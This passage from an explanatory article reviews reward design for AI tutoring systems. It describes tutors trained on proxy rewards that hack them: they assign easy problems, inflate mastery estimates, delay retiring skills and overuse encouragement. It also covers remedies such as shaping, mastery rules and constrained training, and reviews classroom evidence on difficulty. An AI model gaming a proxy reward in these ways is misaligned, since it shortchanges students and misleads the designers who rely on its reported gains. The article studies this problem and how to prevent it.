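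Unlike the reward for correct answers, the reward for gains in knowledge is limited for each skill. An estimate can't rise above 1, so the tutor can earn at most 0.5 in false gains from a skill that starts at 0.5 before it has to move to another. Instead of staying on addition forever, it may rush through the whole course with the easiest problem for each skill and record that the student has mastered the course when they haven't. Two correct answers are enough to raise the estimate from 0.5 to the mastery threshold of 0.95. A student without the skill has a 4% chance of getting two ordinary problems right, but a 64% chance with two very easy ones.

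Designers can reduce false gains by estimating separate guess and slip probabilities for each problem. With the right values, the increases after correct answers and the decreases after wrong ones cancel out, and only the model's allowance for learning raises the average estimate. But standard knowledge tracing also assumes that every problem on a skill is equally likely to teach it, so even with the right values, a problem that teaches nothing would earn the tutor as much reward as one that teaches well. To tell them apart, the designer needs to know how students do on other problems afterwards.

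Potential-based shaping uses the estimates without relying on their accuracy. The tutor earns the estimated gains during the lesson. At the end, it loses the final estimate and receives the student's score on a separate test. Suppose easy problems push the estimate from 0.5 to 0.95. The tutor earns 0.45 along the way and then loses 0.95, for a total of −0.5 before the test score is added. The total would also be −0.5 if the estimate had never moved, so only the test score can make one lesson's reward higher than another's. Bad estimates can still slow the tutor's training, but they can't change which policy is best. The drawback is that the designer again needs a test, with its noise and delay.

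### Learning progress in the classroom

Benjamin Clément, Manuel Lopes and colleagues avoided both tests and standard knowledge tracing in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. They built two tutors that teach children to add, subtract and break up numbers by having them handle money.

ZPDES, the simpler of the two, looks at whether the student's success rate on an activity is rising. Its reward is

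success rate over the most recent answers − success rate over the same number of answers before those.

If a student got one of four exercises right and then three of the next four, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An exercise that the student always gets right or always gets wrong earns 0. A very easy problem with a steady success rate of 85% also earns 0 on average. The tutor keeps a running score of the recent rewards from each activity and chooses activities in proportion to their scores, with some random choices so that it keeps exploring. It also follows an expert's map of which exercises can come next.

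The drawback is that progress takes time to measure. With groups of four answers, the tutor needs eight problems on a skill before it can make its first full comparison. In a 20-problem lesson on two skills, that would take 16 problems. The comparison is also noisy. When a student's success rate stays at 50%, chance alone gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.35.

RiARiT, the other tutor, keeps an estimate c of the student's level in each skill, from 0 to 1. An expert specifies the level q that each exercise requires. The tutor's reward is q − c if the student succeeds at an exercise above their estimated level or fails at one below it, and 0 otherwise. For a student at 0.6, success at an exercise that requires 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2, and success at one that requires 0.4 gives 0. The tutor then adds a fraction of the reward to its estimate. As long as the expert's levels are right,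 success at an easy exercise doesn't count as a gain. If the expert rates an easy exercise as hard, the tutor is rewarded when the student succeeds at it.

The researchers first tested both tutors on simulated students. When every student could learn from every activity, RiARiT taught more than a sequence written by an expert, and ZPDES taught about as much as that sequence. When some students couldn't understand certain activities, both tutors did better than the expert's sequence, which left those students stuck.

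They then ran a trial with 400 pupils aged seven and eight in 11 schools around Bordeaux. Within each class, one group used the expert's sequence, one used ZPDES, one used RiARiT, and a control group did not use the software. The pupils had 40 minutes for the exercises. The table gives the average difficulty level they reached.

| Type of exercise | Expert's sequence | RiARiT | ZPDES |
|---|---|---|---|
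| Buying one object | 5.42 | 4.47 | 2.79 |
| Giving change for one object | 1.66 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Buying two objects | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Giving change for two objects | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Neither tutor stayed with the easiest type of exercise. Pupils using ZPDES got much further with giving change for two objects, the most demanding type, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The differences for the two middle types were smaller and less certain. But 75% of the pupils who followed the expert's sequence succeeded at the hardest level of buying one object, compared with 35% for RiARiT and none for ZPDES. Clément and colleagues explain that ZPDES skipped the harder exercises of this type because pupils were progressing faster on other exercises.

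This is encouraging evidence that a reward for progress can move pupils on to harder work. It is weaker evidence that they learned more, because the level a pupil reaches depends partly on which exercises the tutor offers. Tests taken a few days before and after using the software could have settled the question, but the published comparison pools all three software groups against the control group. The software users improved more, but we can't tell from this whether the two tutors taught more than the expert's sequence. The tests also left out giving change for two objects, where the tutors had their clearest advantage, because that skill was not in the curriculum for that age.

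### When the student is a program

Many of these difficulties are smaller when the student is a machine learning model. It can take thousands of test questions without getting tired, and it doesn't hold back on the pre-test. Researchers can also save a copy of the model, teach the model one set of problems, and then return to the saved copy to try another set.

Such a student also learns less from easy problems. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing reinforcement learning methods for language models can't learn from questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The method that trained Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor, for example, compares each attempt's reward with the average, so when all attempts earn the same reward, training makes none of them more or less likely. A tutor rewarded only for real gains would therefore earn nothing for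 assigning such questions.

Researchers in this area are more concerned with problems that are too hard. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that almost never solves the problems in a dataset gets too little reward to improve. In the paper's system, a teacher model writes practice problems for a student model. The teacher earns its reward when the student improves on a separate set of hard math problems, which the student initially failed in all 128 attempts. Easy practice problems earn the teacher a reward only if they prepare the student for the hard ones. The researchers chose this reward over proxies that don't measure the student's progress.

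A human student can't undo a lesson and try a different one, and every extra test takes time away from teaching. Designers therefore have to choose between slow, noisy tests and estimates that easy problems can inflate.

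## Third position: restrict which problems the tutor may choose

Designers can also leave the reward as it is and limit what the tutor may do. Supporters argue that every reward a tutor can measure is an imperfect proxy for learning, so training will tend to produce a tutor that raises the reward without improving learning. Olukola and Rahimi cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that if a program can follow any policy, including ones that involve chance, essentially the only proxy reward it can never hack is a constant one, which gives it no reason to prefer any action. On this view, designers should rule out harmful choices instead of repeatedly repairing the reward.

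A limit is also easier to check than a reward. A designer can list the problems a limit permits before any student uses the tutor, whereas the effects of a reward become clear only after training.

### Retiring skills the student has mastered

The oldest rule of this kind comes from mastery learning, in which students move on to the next skill only after showing that they can do the current one. A tutor that uses knowledge tracing stops assigning problems on a skill once the estimated probability that the student knows it passes the mastery threshold of 0.95. The rule keeps students from moving on too early, and it also prevents a tutor rewarded for correct answers from continuing to assign problems on skills the student has already mastered.

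Suppose the tutor in the 20-problem lesson starts with addition. Its estimated probability that the student knows addition passes 0.95 after about five problems on average, or after as few as three if the second and third answers are correct. The tutor can then assign only subtraction, even though addition would still earn it more reward. The student finishes the lesson knowing about 1.7 skills on average, compared with one when the tutor could assign addition throughout.

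Retiring a skill at a mastery threshold only works if the tutor's estimate can reach that threshold. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) point out in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* that the usual 0.95 comes from work on Bayesian knowledge tracing. Newer models based on neural networks predict whether the next answer will be correct, not whether the student knows the skill. In the two-skill case, a student who knows addition still gets 10% of problems wrong, so an accurate prediction never rises above 0.90. With a threshold of 0.95, the tutor would never retire addition, and the collapse would continue.

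Models also differ widely on real data. Meng and colleagues tested models on records from ASSISTments with a threshold of 0.80, counting each student's work on one skill as a case. Bayesian knowledge tracing let students advance in 88.9% of cases, compared with only 11.3% for a neural model called Deep Knowledge Tracing.

A stricter threshold can hold weaker students back. Across the models and datasets, students with stronger records advanced up to 3.26 times as often as those with weaker ones. But with a lenient threshold, the tutor may retire skills that students haven't learned or will soon forget. Meng and colleagues cite a randomized study on the learning platform ALEKS in which a stricter rule modestly improved retention, though the effect varied between students and subjects. A tutor that retires skills permanently also can't assign review of them, so designers who care about retention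 need to make an exception for review.

### Would the tutor gain by delaying mastery?

A tutor rewarded for correct answers loses its most reliable source of reward when it retires a skill. The reward therefore favors keeping the mastery estimate below the threshold, if the tutor can do so without losing much reward.

When every problem tests a single skill, delay is expensive because the same correct answers that earn reward also raise the estimate. We can see this by writing the estimate as odds, P(L)/(1 − P(L)), so that 0.95 becomes 19 to 1. With the guess and slip probabilities used above, a correct addition answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a wrong one divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. The allowance for learning then multiplies them by at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. One correct answer and one wrong answer together multiply the odds by at least

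4.5 × (1/8) × 1.43² ≈ 1.15.

The estimate therefore rises even if the student gets every second problem wrong. To keep it below 0.95 indefinitely, the tutor would need more wrong answers than correct ones, so its average reward would be negative. Moving on to 20 subtraction problems would earn 3.7 points. Near the end of a lesson, delaying could still score higher than moving on, since five subtraction problems would lose 1.7 points on average. But the tutor would need a way to make a student who knows addition get addition problems wrong, such as a supply of unusually hard ones.

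The tutor can delay teaching a new skill much more easily when problems combine several skills. Tutoring systems commonly allow any problem that includes at least one unmastered skill. Suppose a student has learned addition, and each problem has four addition steps and one subtraction step. Four of these problems contain 20 steps and earn the tutor about 11.2 points, but give the student only a 34% chance of learning subtraction. Twenty steps of subtraction alone earn the tutor 3.7 points and give the student an 88% chance. The tutor can therefore follow the mastery rule and still spend most of the lesson on addition.

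Some existing systems offer a similar rule. Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, describe one called Mastery Easy, which picks the easiest problem that includes at least one unmastered skill. They also measured *overpractice*, practice on skills the student has already mastered, in records from 164 middle-school students solving equations. Students averaged 18.3 steps that involved simplifying a division, 9.8 of them after mastery, but only 0.9 steps that involved combining variable terms, a skill that 6.7% of students mastered.

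To reduce overpractice, Xia and colleagues proposed ending a problem once all the remaining steps test skills the student has mastered. This cut overpractice by 35.7% for simulated students whose tutor favored hard problems. Ending problems early would help less with a tutor rewarded for delaying mastery, because the tutor could pick problems in which the unmastered step came last.

In *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) tested limits on a similarly bad way of choosing. In their simulation, students choose which skill to practice, and the system then picks a problem. One cautious strategy chooses the skill whose estimated mastery would fall least if the student did badly, which favors skills the student already knows. This strategy led to about 30 steps of overpractice in equation solving and 29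 in graph reading, compared with averages of 1.7 and 3.2 for seven other strategies.

The cautious strategy's overpractice fell to 1.8 and 3.2 steps when the system offered only skills just short of mastery, and to 12.9 and 14.5 steps when it offered only skills far from mastery. Most of the other strategies barely changed under either limit. The results support using limits as a safeguard, since the limits helped bad strategies most and did little harm to good ones. But Noh and colleagues measured efficiency in simulated students, who cannot become frustrated with the limits or give up.

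Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor with similar rules in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. They redesigned four units of a middle-school math tutor to give priority to unmastered skills and add short tasks on difficult ones. In the equation units, the new version also completed the remaining steps for students once they had mastered all the skills involved. Each of the 123 students used both versions for three sessions of 20 to 25 minutes, in random order.

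Practice was harder with the redesigned tutor, and students spent about 23% more time actively working. But Lyu and colleagues found no reliable reduction in overpractice. Test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.20 with the redesigned tutor and 0.21 with the old one. Students' total mastery, by an estimate of the kind the tutor uses, was higher with the redesigned tutor, but that tutor covered five more skills, and average mastery per skill was about the same.

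Lyu and colleagues suggest that students had too little time to practice and that the tests left out some of the new skills. The redesign changed hints and tasks as well as the rules for choosing problems, and neither version learned from a reward. The study therefore shows that rules which look efficient in a simulation may not improve test scores in a short classroom trial, but we can't infer from it how well they would restrain a tutor rewarded for correct answers.

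### Four constraints and a severity index

Olukola and Rahimi propose a broader set of limits for their simulated Python tutor, the one that overused encouragement. They define four constraints:

- **Prerequisites.** The tutor may teach a concept only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is at least 0.5.
- **Progress.** Over any 10 interactions, average mastery of the concepts that the student is ready for but hasn't mastered must rise by at least 0.0023.
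- **Minimum cognitive demand.** Over any 10 interactions, the tutor's actions must have an average demand of at least 0.4. Encouragement counts as 0, a hint as 0.3, an exercise as 0.8 and a challenge as 1.
- **Engagement tied to mastery.** After the first 10 interactions, the total reward for engagement must not exceed 1.2 times the total for mastery, with both on the same scale.

The constrained tutor has the same mixed reward as before, but it has to follow the prerequisite and minimum-demand rules. The researchers didn't enforce the other two rules and only checked afterwards how often each tutor broke them.

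These checks supply the violation rates in the Reward Hacking Severity Index, which has the full formula

index = (R / R_max) × √[(v₂² + v₃² + v₄²) / 3].

Here R is the tutor's total reward and R_max is the highest total that any version earned. The three v terms are the shares of checks in which the tutor broke the progress, demand and engagement rules. The index leaves out the prerequisite rule because no version broke it.

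| | Engagement reward | Mixed reward | Mastery reward | Mixed reward with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke progress rule | 53.8% | 51.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Broke demand rule | 70.8% | 58.0% | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| Broke engagement rule | 67.7% | 70.4% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Reward as a share of the highest | 1.000 | 0.524 | 0.319 | 0.433 |
| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.102 |

The constraints reduced the mixed-reward tutor's index from 0.317 to 0.102, and its use of encouragement from 32.6% of interactions to 12.2%. Some of the drop in the index was inevitable, because the index counts violations of the demand rule, which the constrained tutor had to follow. The average of the other two terms still falls from about 0.32 to 0.12. But the unconstrained tutor with the mastery reward does better on that average, at about 0.09.

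The simulated students also learned about as much from the mastery-reward tutor as from the constrained one. Struggling students gained 0.014 with the mastery-reward tutor and 0.013 with the constrained tutor, while advanced students gained 0.021 and 0.022. In this simulation, constraints largely made up for a badly mixed reward but had no clear advantage over rewarding mastery directly.

The results also depend on thresholds the researchers chose. They first required a progress gain of 0.02, but every tutor failed every check. They then lowered the required gain to 0.0023 so that the mastery-reward tutor would pass about 75% of the time. They also rescored the sessions with a minimum demand of 0.45 or 0.5 instead of 0.4. The mastery-reward tutor then had a lower index than the constrained tutor in all eight comparisons, although the constrained tutor had no chance to adapt to the higher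 minimum.

Olukola and Rahimi removed each enforced constraint in turn to find out which mattered most. The index rose to 0.240 without prerequisites and 0.264 without minimum demand. Without minimum demand, some tutors repeated a single action for almost a whole session. One gave 140 examples in 150 interactions, and another gave 133 messages of encouragement. The researchers conclude that minimum demand is the most important safeguard.

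This conclusion rests mainly on the repetition, because the difference between 0.240 and 0.264 is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found that when they removed only the prerequisite rule, the tutor broke the demand rule in 60.4% of checks, even though that rule was supposed to remain in force. They suggest that prerequisites had encouraged a wider variety of actions, but this doesn't explain why the tutor was able to break the demand rule.

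The minimum demand rule also wouldn't stop the tutor from settling on easy problems. Every exercise has a demand of 0.8, however easy the student finds it, so a tutor that assigned only addition exercises would always satisfy the rule. Olukola and Rahimi make a similar point about exercises on concepts that students have already mastered. The progress rule would catch this behavior, but the researchers didn't enforce it.

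### Training within the limits

In a later paper, Olukola and Rahimi introduce Mastery-Conditioned Constrained Policy Optimization, or MC-CPO, which applies the limits during training. The tutor is rewarded only for engagement. At each step, the program gives zero probability to any concept whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered. The other three constraints become costs, each with a budget, and training looks for the policy with the highest value of

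engagement − λ₂(cost₂ − budget₂) − λ₃(cost₃ − budget₃) − λ₄(cost₄ − budget₄).

Each λ sets the size of a penalty on the reward. It rises while the quantity it constrains is over its limit, and falls towards zero while that quantity is under the limit. This part of MC-CPO works like the penalty Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for leaked answers, except that training adjusts the size of the penalty automatically.

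The strongest guarantee is that the tutor can't choose a concept with an unmet prerequisite, whatever it learns, because the program removes that choice. But the guarantee depends on estimated mastery, so it doesn't protect a student whose mastery is overestimated. Under a second theorem, training eventually meets the budgets if the numbers of states and actions are finite and other technical conditions hold. This theorem doesn't cover the neural networks used in the larger experiments.

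Olukola and Rahimi also argue that designers should apply limits during training instead of filtering out bad actions afterwards. In their simplest example, a useless action earns a reward of 1 and a useful one earns 0.6, so an unconstrained tutor learns to choose the useless action almost every time. If a filter then blocks that action without substituting the useful one, the tutor earns almost nothing. The MC-CPO tutor earns 0.6, as would a filtered tutor if the filter substituted the useful action. In a longer test with five concepts, the MC-CPO tutor still chose the useless action 30% of the time.

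The paper's most striking results are for simulated students, whose mastery gain increased by 18.3% for Junyi Academy and 54.0% for XES3G5M. No student on either platform used an MC-CPO tutor. The researchers used the two platforms' records, which they also analyzed for activity without learning, to work out the prerequisites among 14 concepts for each platform. They then built these prerequisites into a training environment and trained the tutors there for a million steps.

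It's also unclear how much the records influenced the simulation. The unconstrained tutor's results for XES3G5M are identical to those from an invented environment with 15 concepts on all five measures the paper reports for both. Environments with different concepts would be unlikely to produce identical results. MC-CPO met all its budgets in only 20% of runs for XES3G5M and in none for Junyi Academy, where its measure of insufficient progress rose slightly.

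Olukola and Rahimi conclude that changing the reward is not enough, because a tutor trained with fixed penalties did no better than an unconstrained one. But that tutor seems to have been poorly trained, so the comparison doesn't show that a well-trained one would fail. In their 15-concept environment, MC-CPO earned 1.9 points less for engagement than the penalized tutor, but its penalized costs were about 4 points lower. MC-CPO would therefore have scored higher on the penalized reward than the tutor trained to maximize that reward.

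### What prerequisites leave available

Prerequisite rules prevent a tutor from assigning problems that a student isn't ready for. They don't remove easy problems, because the list of permitted concepts only gets longer as the student learns.

Suppose addition is a prerequisite for subtraction in the two-skill case. The tutor can assign only addition until the student masters it, and either skill after that. A policy of assigning only addition is therefore always allowed. It still earns more reward than any other policy, so the prerequisite rule does not prevent the collapse.

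Adding the mastery rule closes this gap. The tutor must assign addition until the student masters it, and then subtraction. The reward no longer affects the order, because the rules determine every choice.

A larger course leaves the tutor more freedom. In the Python course, a student who has learned about variables and basic data types is ready for string operations, arithmetic, input and output, or lists. A tutor rewarded for correct answers could start with whichever topic brings the most correct answers and leave the hardest until last. It would still have to move on eventually, as long as the mastery rule retired each concept.

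But a rule about concepts still lets the tutor choose the easiest problem on each one, which can produce the same false mastery as a reward for estimated gains. Designers can also limit the choice of problems within a concept. When Noh and colleagues made the system favor harder problems within whichever skill the student chose, the cautious strategy's overpractice in equation solving fell from about 30 steps to 2, almost as large a drop as the best limit on skills produced.

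## Do easy problems hold students back?

All three remedies push the tutor towards harder problems than it would otherwise choose. This helps students only if they learn less from easy problems, and the evidence on that depends on which outcome is measured. Researchers have measured how often students succeed during practice, how much they practice, and how well they do later without help. If a tutor is rewarded for correct answers, a higher success rate directly increases its reward, and more practice does too if students stay longer. The designer usually wants students to do better later without help, but a change that improves one outcome can leave another the same or make it worse.

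### Why success during practice can mislead

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for changes that make practice harder but help people remember more later. A standard example is spacing, or leaving time between attempts at the same material. An unclear explanation also makes practice harder, but there is no reason to expect it to help.

Suppose a vocabulary program asks for the same word twice in a row. The student will almost certainly get it right the second time, because they have just seen the answer. They are more likely to fail if they practice 20 other words first, but according to one common theory, a successful recall strengthens the memory more when it is harder. Success during practice therefore depends partly on how recently the student saw the answer, which has little to do with what they will know next week. A tutor rewarded for correct answers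 could earn more reward by repeating each word immediately, even if all the words were equally hard.

Bjork argues that people should practice an item when they are about to forget it. Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, tested how far to take this advice when study time is limited. People learned Japanese–English word pairs from a program that estimated their chance of recalling each word. The program always chose the word whose estimated chance was closest to a threshold but still below it. Five groups had thresholds of 40%, 70%, 86%, 94% and 98%. A sixth group saw each word about every 15 trials, however well they knew it. Everyone worked at their own pace, but after a wrong answer the program showed the correct pair for four seconds.

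On a later test, the group with the 86% threshold recalled 48% of the words, and the group with the 94% threshold recalled 47%. The 94% group recalled about 40% more words than the 40%-threshold group or the group with fixed spacing. The 98% group also did significantly worse than the 86% and 94% groups. Eglington and Pavlik had predicted this, because such a high threshold makes the program repeat a small set of words too soon. The 70% group's results were not clearly different from any other group's.

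The 40% threshold did badly largely because wrong answers take longer. Suppose a correct answer takes 3 seconds and a wrong one takes 9, including the feedback. In 22 minutes, a student who succeeds 94% of the time can make about 390 attempts, while one who succeeds 40% of the time can make only 200. Students at the harder level would have to learn nearly twice as much from each attempt to make up the difference.

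This experiment supports making practice somewhat difficult, but less difficult than Bjork's advice might suggest. The thresholds differed from actual success rates because people knew few of the words early in practice, so the program had to choose words well below the threshold. The best threshold may also be lower for other material. Eglington and Pavlik expect harder practice to work better where failures teach more or take less time. A student who spends five minutes on a math problem before getting it wrong may learn much more from the attempt than someone who fails to recall a Japanese word.

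### The 85% rule

Some writers on education take a target success rate from the "85% rule". Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived the rule mathematically for one kind of learner and one kind of task. The task is to sort examples into two categories, for instance by judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The learner adjusts slightly after each answer, in the direction that reduces its errors. Engineers use this method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks.

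Write Δ for how clear an example is, so that a larger Δ means an easier example. The learner perceives Δ plus some random noise, which follows a bell curve, and makes a mistake when the noise tips it to the wrong side. Write β for the learner's precision, which increases with learning. The chance of a mistake is

error rate = F(−βΔ),

where F gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A small increase in precision reduces the error rate by an amount proportional to

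Δ × e^(−β²Δ²/2).

The second factor is close to zero for very easy examples, because the learner has almost no errors left to remove, and Δ is close to zero for very hard ones, where the learner is practically guessing. The product is largest when βΔ = 1. At that point the error rate is F(−1), or 15.87%, so the success rate is about 84%. The best success rate stays the same as the learner improves, but the examples have to get harder to maintain it.

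The exact number depends on the noise distribution, and two others give 82% and 75%. Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of a simple neural network, a larger one that sorted handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. Learning was fastest at or near 85% in all three, but none of these tests involved people. They also note that some learners have no best difficulty. For example, a learner with a perfect memory that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule would learn the same amount from a set of examples in any order.

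The rule is therefore not a finding about schoolchildren. In this model, a learner who knows nothing still gets 50% right because there are only two categories, so a 50% success rate means guessing and no learning. A child who solves half of a set of written subtraction problems is not guessing, since a random number would almost never be correct. The model also leaves out forgetting, boredom, the time each problem takes and students quitting.

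Later papers have nevertheless applied the 85% rule to people. *A Functional Contextualist Approach to Mastery Learning in Vocational Education and Training* presents a failure rate of about 15% as optimal for learning, citing a "machine learning analysis". *A Precision Computational Framework for sLORETA Neurofeedback in Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes the rule as a calculation for a "normal population", then subtracts another 15 points to get a 70% target for patients, a step that has no basis in the derivation.

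The model is more useful for showing how much learning slows when a designer misses the best success rate. According to its formulas, a learner kept at 95% success needs about 1.4 times as many examples to reach a given precision as one kept at 84%. A learner kept at 70% needs about 1.3 times as many, and one kept at 99% needs about 3.9 times as many. Even this idealized learner learns fairly well across a wide range of success rates, but it needs far more examples when success is almost certain.

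The losses also grow if the examples never get harder. Suppose two learners start at 84% success. One gets harder examples as it improves, while the other stays at the original difficulty. The second learner needs about 1.4 times as many examples to double its precision and about five times as many to triple it. By the time its precision has tripled, it is getting 99.9% of the examples right.

### When easier problems lead to more practice

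Children did better with easier practice in an experiment by Jansen, Louwerse and colleagues (2013), *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety*. The researchers divided 207 children in grades 3 to 6 into a control group and three groups that used Math Garden for six weeks. Each of the three groups had a different target success rate. The program matched problems to each child's ability so that weaker and stronger children in the same group would succeed at about the same rate.

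The children took a timed arithmetic test before and after the six weeks. *An investigation of boys' and girls' emotional experience of math* (Erturan and Jansen, 2015) describes the test as four sheets of 50 problems, one each for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with two minutes per sheet. The children averaged about 137 correct answers out of 200 before practicing.

Only the groups that used Math Garden improved on the test. The higher a group's success rate, the more problems the children attempted and the more their scores rose. Math anxiety fell by the same amount in every group, including the control group, so lower anxiety doesn't explain the difference. Jansen and colleagues suggest that success led the children to practice more, and that the extra practice improved their scores.

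If that explanation is right, an easy problem may still teach less than a harder one. For example, 200 easy problems that each teach 0.8 units teach 160 units in total, while 120 harder problems that each teach 1 unit teach 120. The test also favored easy practice because it rewarded quick answers to basic problems. On a test of unfamiliar or multi-step problems, practice with a lower success rate might have led to better scores.

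The experiment doesn't support leaving children on the same easy problems either. Because Math Garden adapted to each child's ability, even children in the group with the highest success rate got harder problems as they improved.

In a larger study of a math game, players also practiced more when the game was easier, but there are signs that they learned more slowly. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) used a game in which players hit ships and submarines by estimating numbers on a number line. The first experiment randomly assigned a target size to each of 10,478 game sessions. Larger targets made the game easier by accepting less accurate estimates.

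| Largest error that still hits the target | Success rate | Average attempts | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the line | 29% | 12.6 | 60.9 |
| 5% of the line | 43% | 14.6 | 66.5 |
| 10% of the line | 63% | 17.0 | 71.6 |

The players' estimates were about equally accurate with all three target sizes. More estimates counted as hits when the targets were larger, and that was enough to keep people playing longer.

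The second experiment covered 69,642 sessions and included much easier versions, with targets up to 40% of the length of the line. It also varied the time limit, the numbers that players had to estimate and the order of those numbers. Players again tended to stay longer when the game was easier, and Lomas and colleagues found no point beyond which making it easier led players to leave sooner. They acknowledge that they had too little data on success rates above 90% to rule out such a point, and the success rates of students whose tutor has come to assign only easy problems would fall in that range.

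The researchers measured learning by how quickly players' estimates improved over their first 30 attempts. Among 1,392 players who estimated decimals and made more than 30 attempts, those with larger targets improved more slowly (p = 0.02). But these players were unusually persistent, since the average session in the first experiment had fewer than 20 attempts. The researchers also measured improvement only inside the game, so the slower learning might not have shown up on a later test.

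The extra practice could make up for some of the slower learning. In the first experiment, players with the largest targets made about 35% more attempts than players with the smallest. If learning adds up evenly over attempts, players learn more in total from the easy version as long as they learn more than about 74% as much per attempt as they would from the hard version. The easy version loses this advantage when practice time is fixed, as in a class period.

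Success was not the only thing that kept people playing. Immediately repeating a number the player had missed raised success rates but had little effect on how long people played. People also played longer with a set of 45 fractions than with a set of six that was about equally hard. A tutor that keeps assigning the same few easy problems might therefore produce less extra practice than these experiments suggest.

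Students may also accept hard work more readily when it comes with some easy problems. LEAD Graduate School & Research Network's *How adding easier maths tasks motivates pupils* (2025) describes an experiment by Finn, Miele and Wigfield with 281 third-graders and 289 sixth-graders. The students worked on a set of ten difficult math problems and a longer set that added five easier ones. Both age groups preferred the longer set, and it made little difference whether the easier problems came at the beginning, middle or end. This preference supports mixing in easy problems to make hard work more appealing, but it doesn't show that students learned more.

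### Weaker and stronger students

The same problem may be easy for one student and hard for another, so giving everyone the same problems affects weaker and stronger students differently. In Eglington and Pavlik's simulations with fixed spacing, stronger students completed more practice in the same time because they made fewer time-consuming mistakes. When the program adjusted to each student's chance of recall, the number of attempts no longer depended on ability. Weaker students got more practice on easier words, which made the schedule fairer in this case.

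This is a good reason to adapt difficulty to the student, but not to give every student the same success rate. Lomas and colleagues suggest that beginners may need easy problems at first and enjoy a challenge only after gaining some skill. In their second experiment, both weaker and stronger players played more when time limits were longer and targets were larger, but only the weaker players stayed longer when the game immediately repeated the numbers they had missed. The weaker players' estimates also improved faster, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

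Another option is to let students choose their own success rate. *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (2016) examined the choices of 40,329 Dutch primary-school children who could pick a high, medium or low rate. Their preferences varied with age, gender and ability. But in an experiment with 192 children in grades 3 to 6, those who could choose did not practice more, improve more or feel more confident about math. A child's preference may therefore be a poor guide to the success rate at which they learn best.

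### Choosing a target, and recognizing a collapse

These studies don't support one target success rate for every tutor. The best threshold for learning Japanese words depended on how long people took to recover from a mistake. Children in Math Garden did best with the highest success rate, partly because they could respond to success by practicing more. Number-line players seemed to learn fastest per attempt with smaller targets, which they hit less often. A designer who rewards a tutor for staying near a target success rate should choose that rate for the particular subject and students, then test it with a later exam that students take without help.

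An approximate target may still be good enough. For quick recall with limited study time, a threshold of about 86% to 94% is a reasonable starting point, based on Eglington and Pavlik's results. Designers of math tutors have less evidence to guide them, but problems that are somewhat too easy may do little harm, and may even help if students practice more as a result.

Assigning only easy problems does more harm than assigning too many of them. In the two-skill case, a student needs 22 subtraction problems to have a 90% chance of learning subtraction. That takes 44 problems in total if half are subtraction, and 88 if only a quarter are. Doubling the wait is a real setback, but the student can recover from it. If the tutor assigns only addition, the student never learns subtraction.

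The success rate alone doesn't reliably distinguish a tutor that assigns harder problems as the student improves from one that keeps assigning easy ones. Suppose a student's ability in the Rasch model rises from 0 to 2. If the tutor raises the difficulty of its problems from −2.2 to −0.2, the success rate stays at 90%. If it keeps the difficulty at −2.2, the success rate rises to 98.5%. Both rates are high, but only the first tutor has given the student harder work. Designers can tell the tutors apart by tracking problem difficulty as the student improves.

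## What trials with students show about the choice of reward

Many tutors trained to increase learning have done better in trials than other ways of choosing what students do next. But researchers have almost never compared two tutors that differ only in their reward, so we can't tell from most trials whether the reward caused the better results.

### About 40 experiments up to 2018

By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments that compared a learned teaching policy with at least one alternative. In 21 of them, a learned policy beat every alternative, usually on a test or on the time students took to master the material. Four more showed a benefit only for lower-performing students, four had mixed results, and ten showed no significant difference. In one, the alternative did better.

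The results depended heavily on what the tutor chose. When students had to memorize pairs, such as foreign words and their translations, learned policies beat every alternative in 11 of 14 experiments, and the tutors could draw on well-tested models of memory. When the tutor chose between types of activity, learned policies beat every alternative in four of ten experiments and helped only lower performers in another four. When the tutor chose the order of material that builds on earlier material, no experiment found that a learned policy beat every alternative. This last choice is closest to Brunskill's case of addition and subtraction.

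Many of the alternatives were weak. About 70% of the experiments that found a benefit compared the learned policy only with random choice or with other learned policies that had no record of success. Only about a third of the experiments that found no benefit relied on such weak comparisons. Learned policies also did worse in classrooms, where they beat the alternatives in 3 of 15 experiments.

We can't use these experiments to compare rewards, because nearly all of the tutors were designed to increase how much or how fast students learned. The two exceptions were ADVISOR, which was rewarded for reducing the time students took per problem, and a 2014 tutor that chose levels in a fractions game and was rewarded for the number of levels players completed. Both tutors improved the measure they were rewarded for, but neither result shows whether students learned more.

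Even a policy chosen to raise test scores may not raise them. In an experiment with 220 fourth- and fifth-graders, researchers tested a policy they had chosen to raise scores on a 16-point fractions test. It assigned the quickest problems first and skipped those that tested only mastered skills. Most of the researchers' student models predicted that it would add at least one point compared with a simpler policy, but students averaged 7.97 points with it and 8.12 with the simpler one. The "quick" problems were slow when they came first; they had looked quick because students in the earlier data had usually reached them after a lot of practice.

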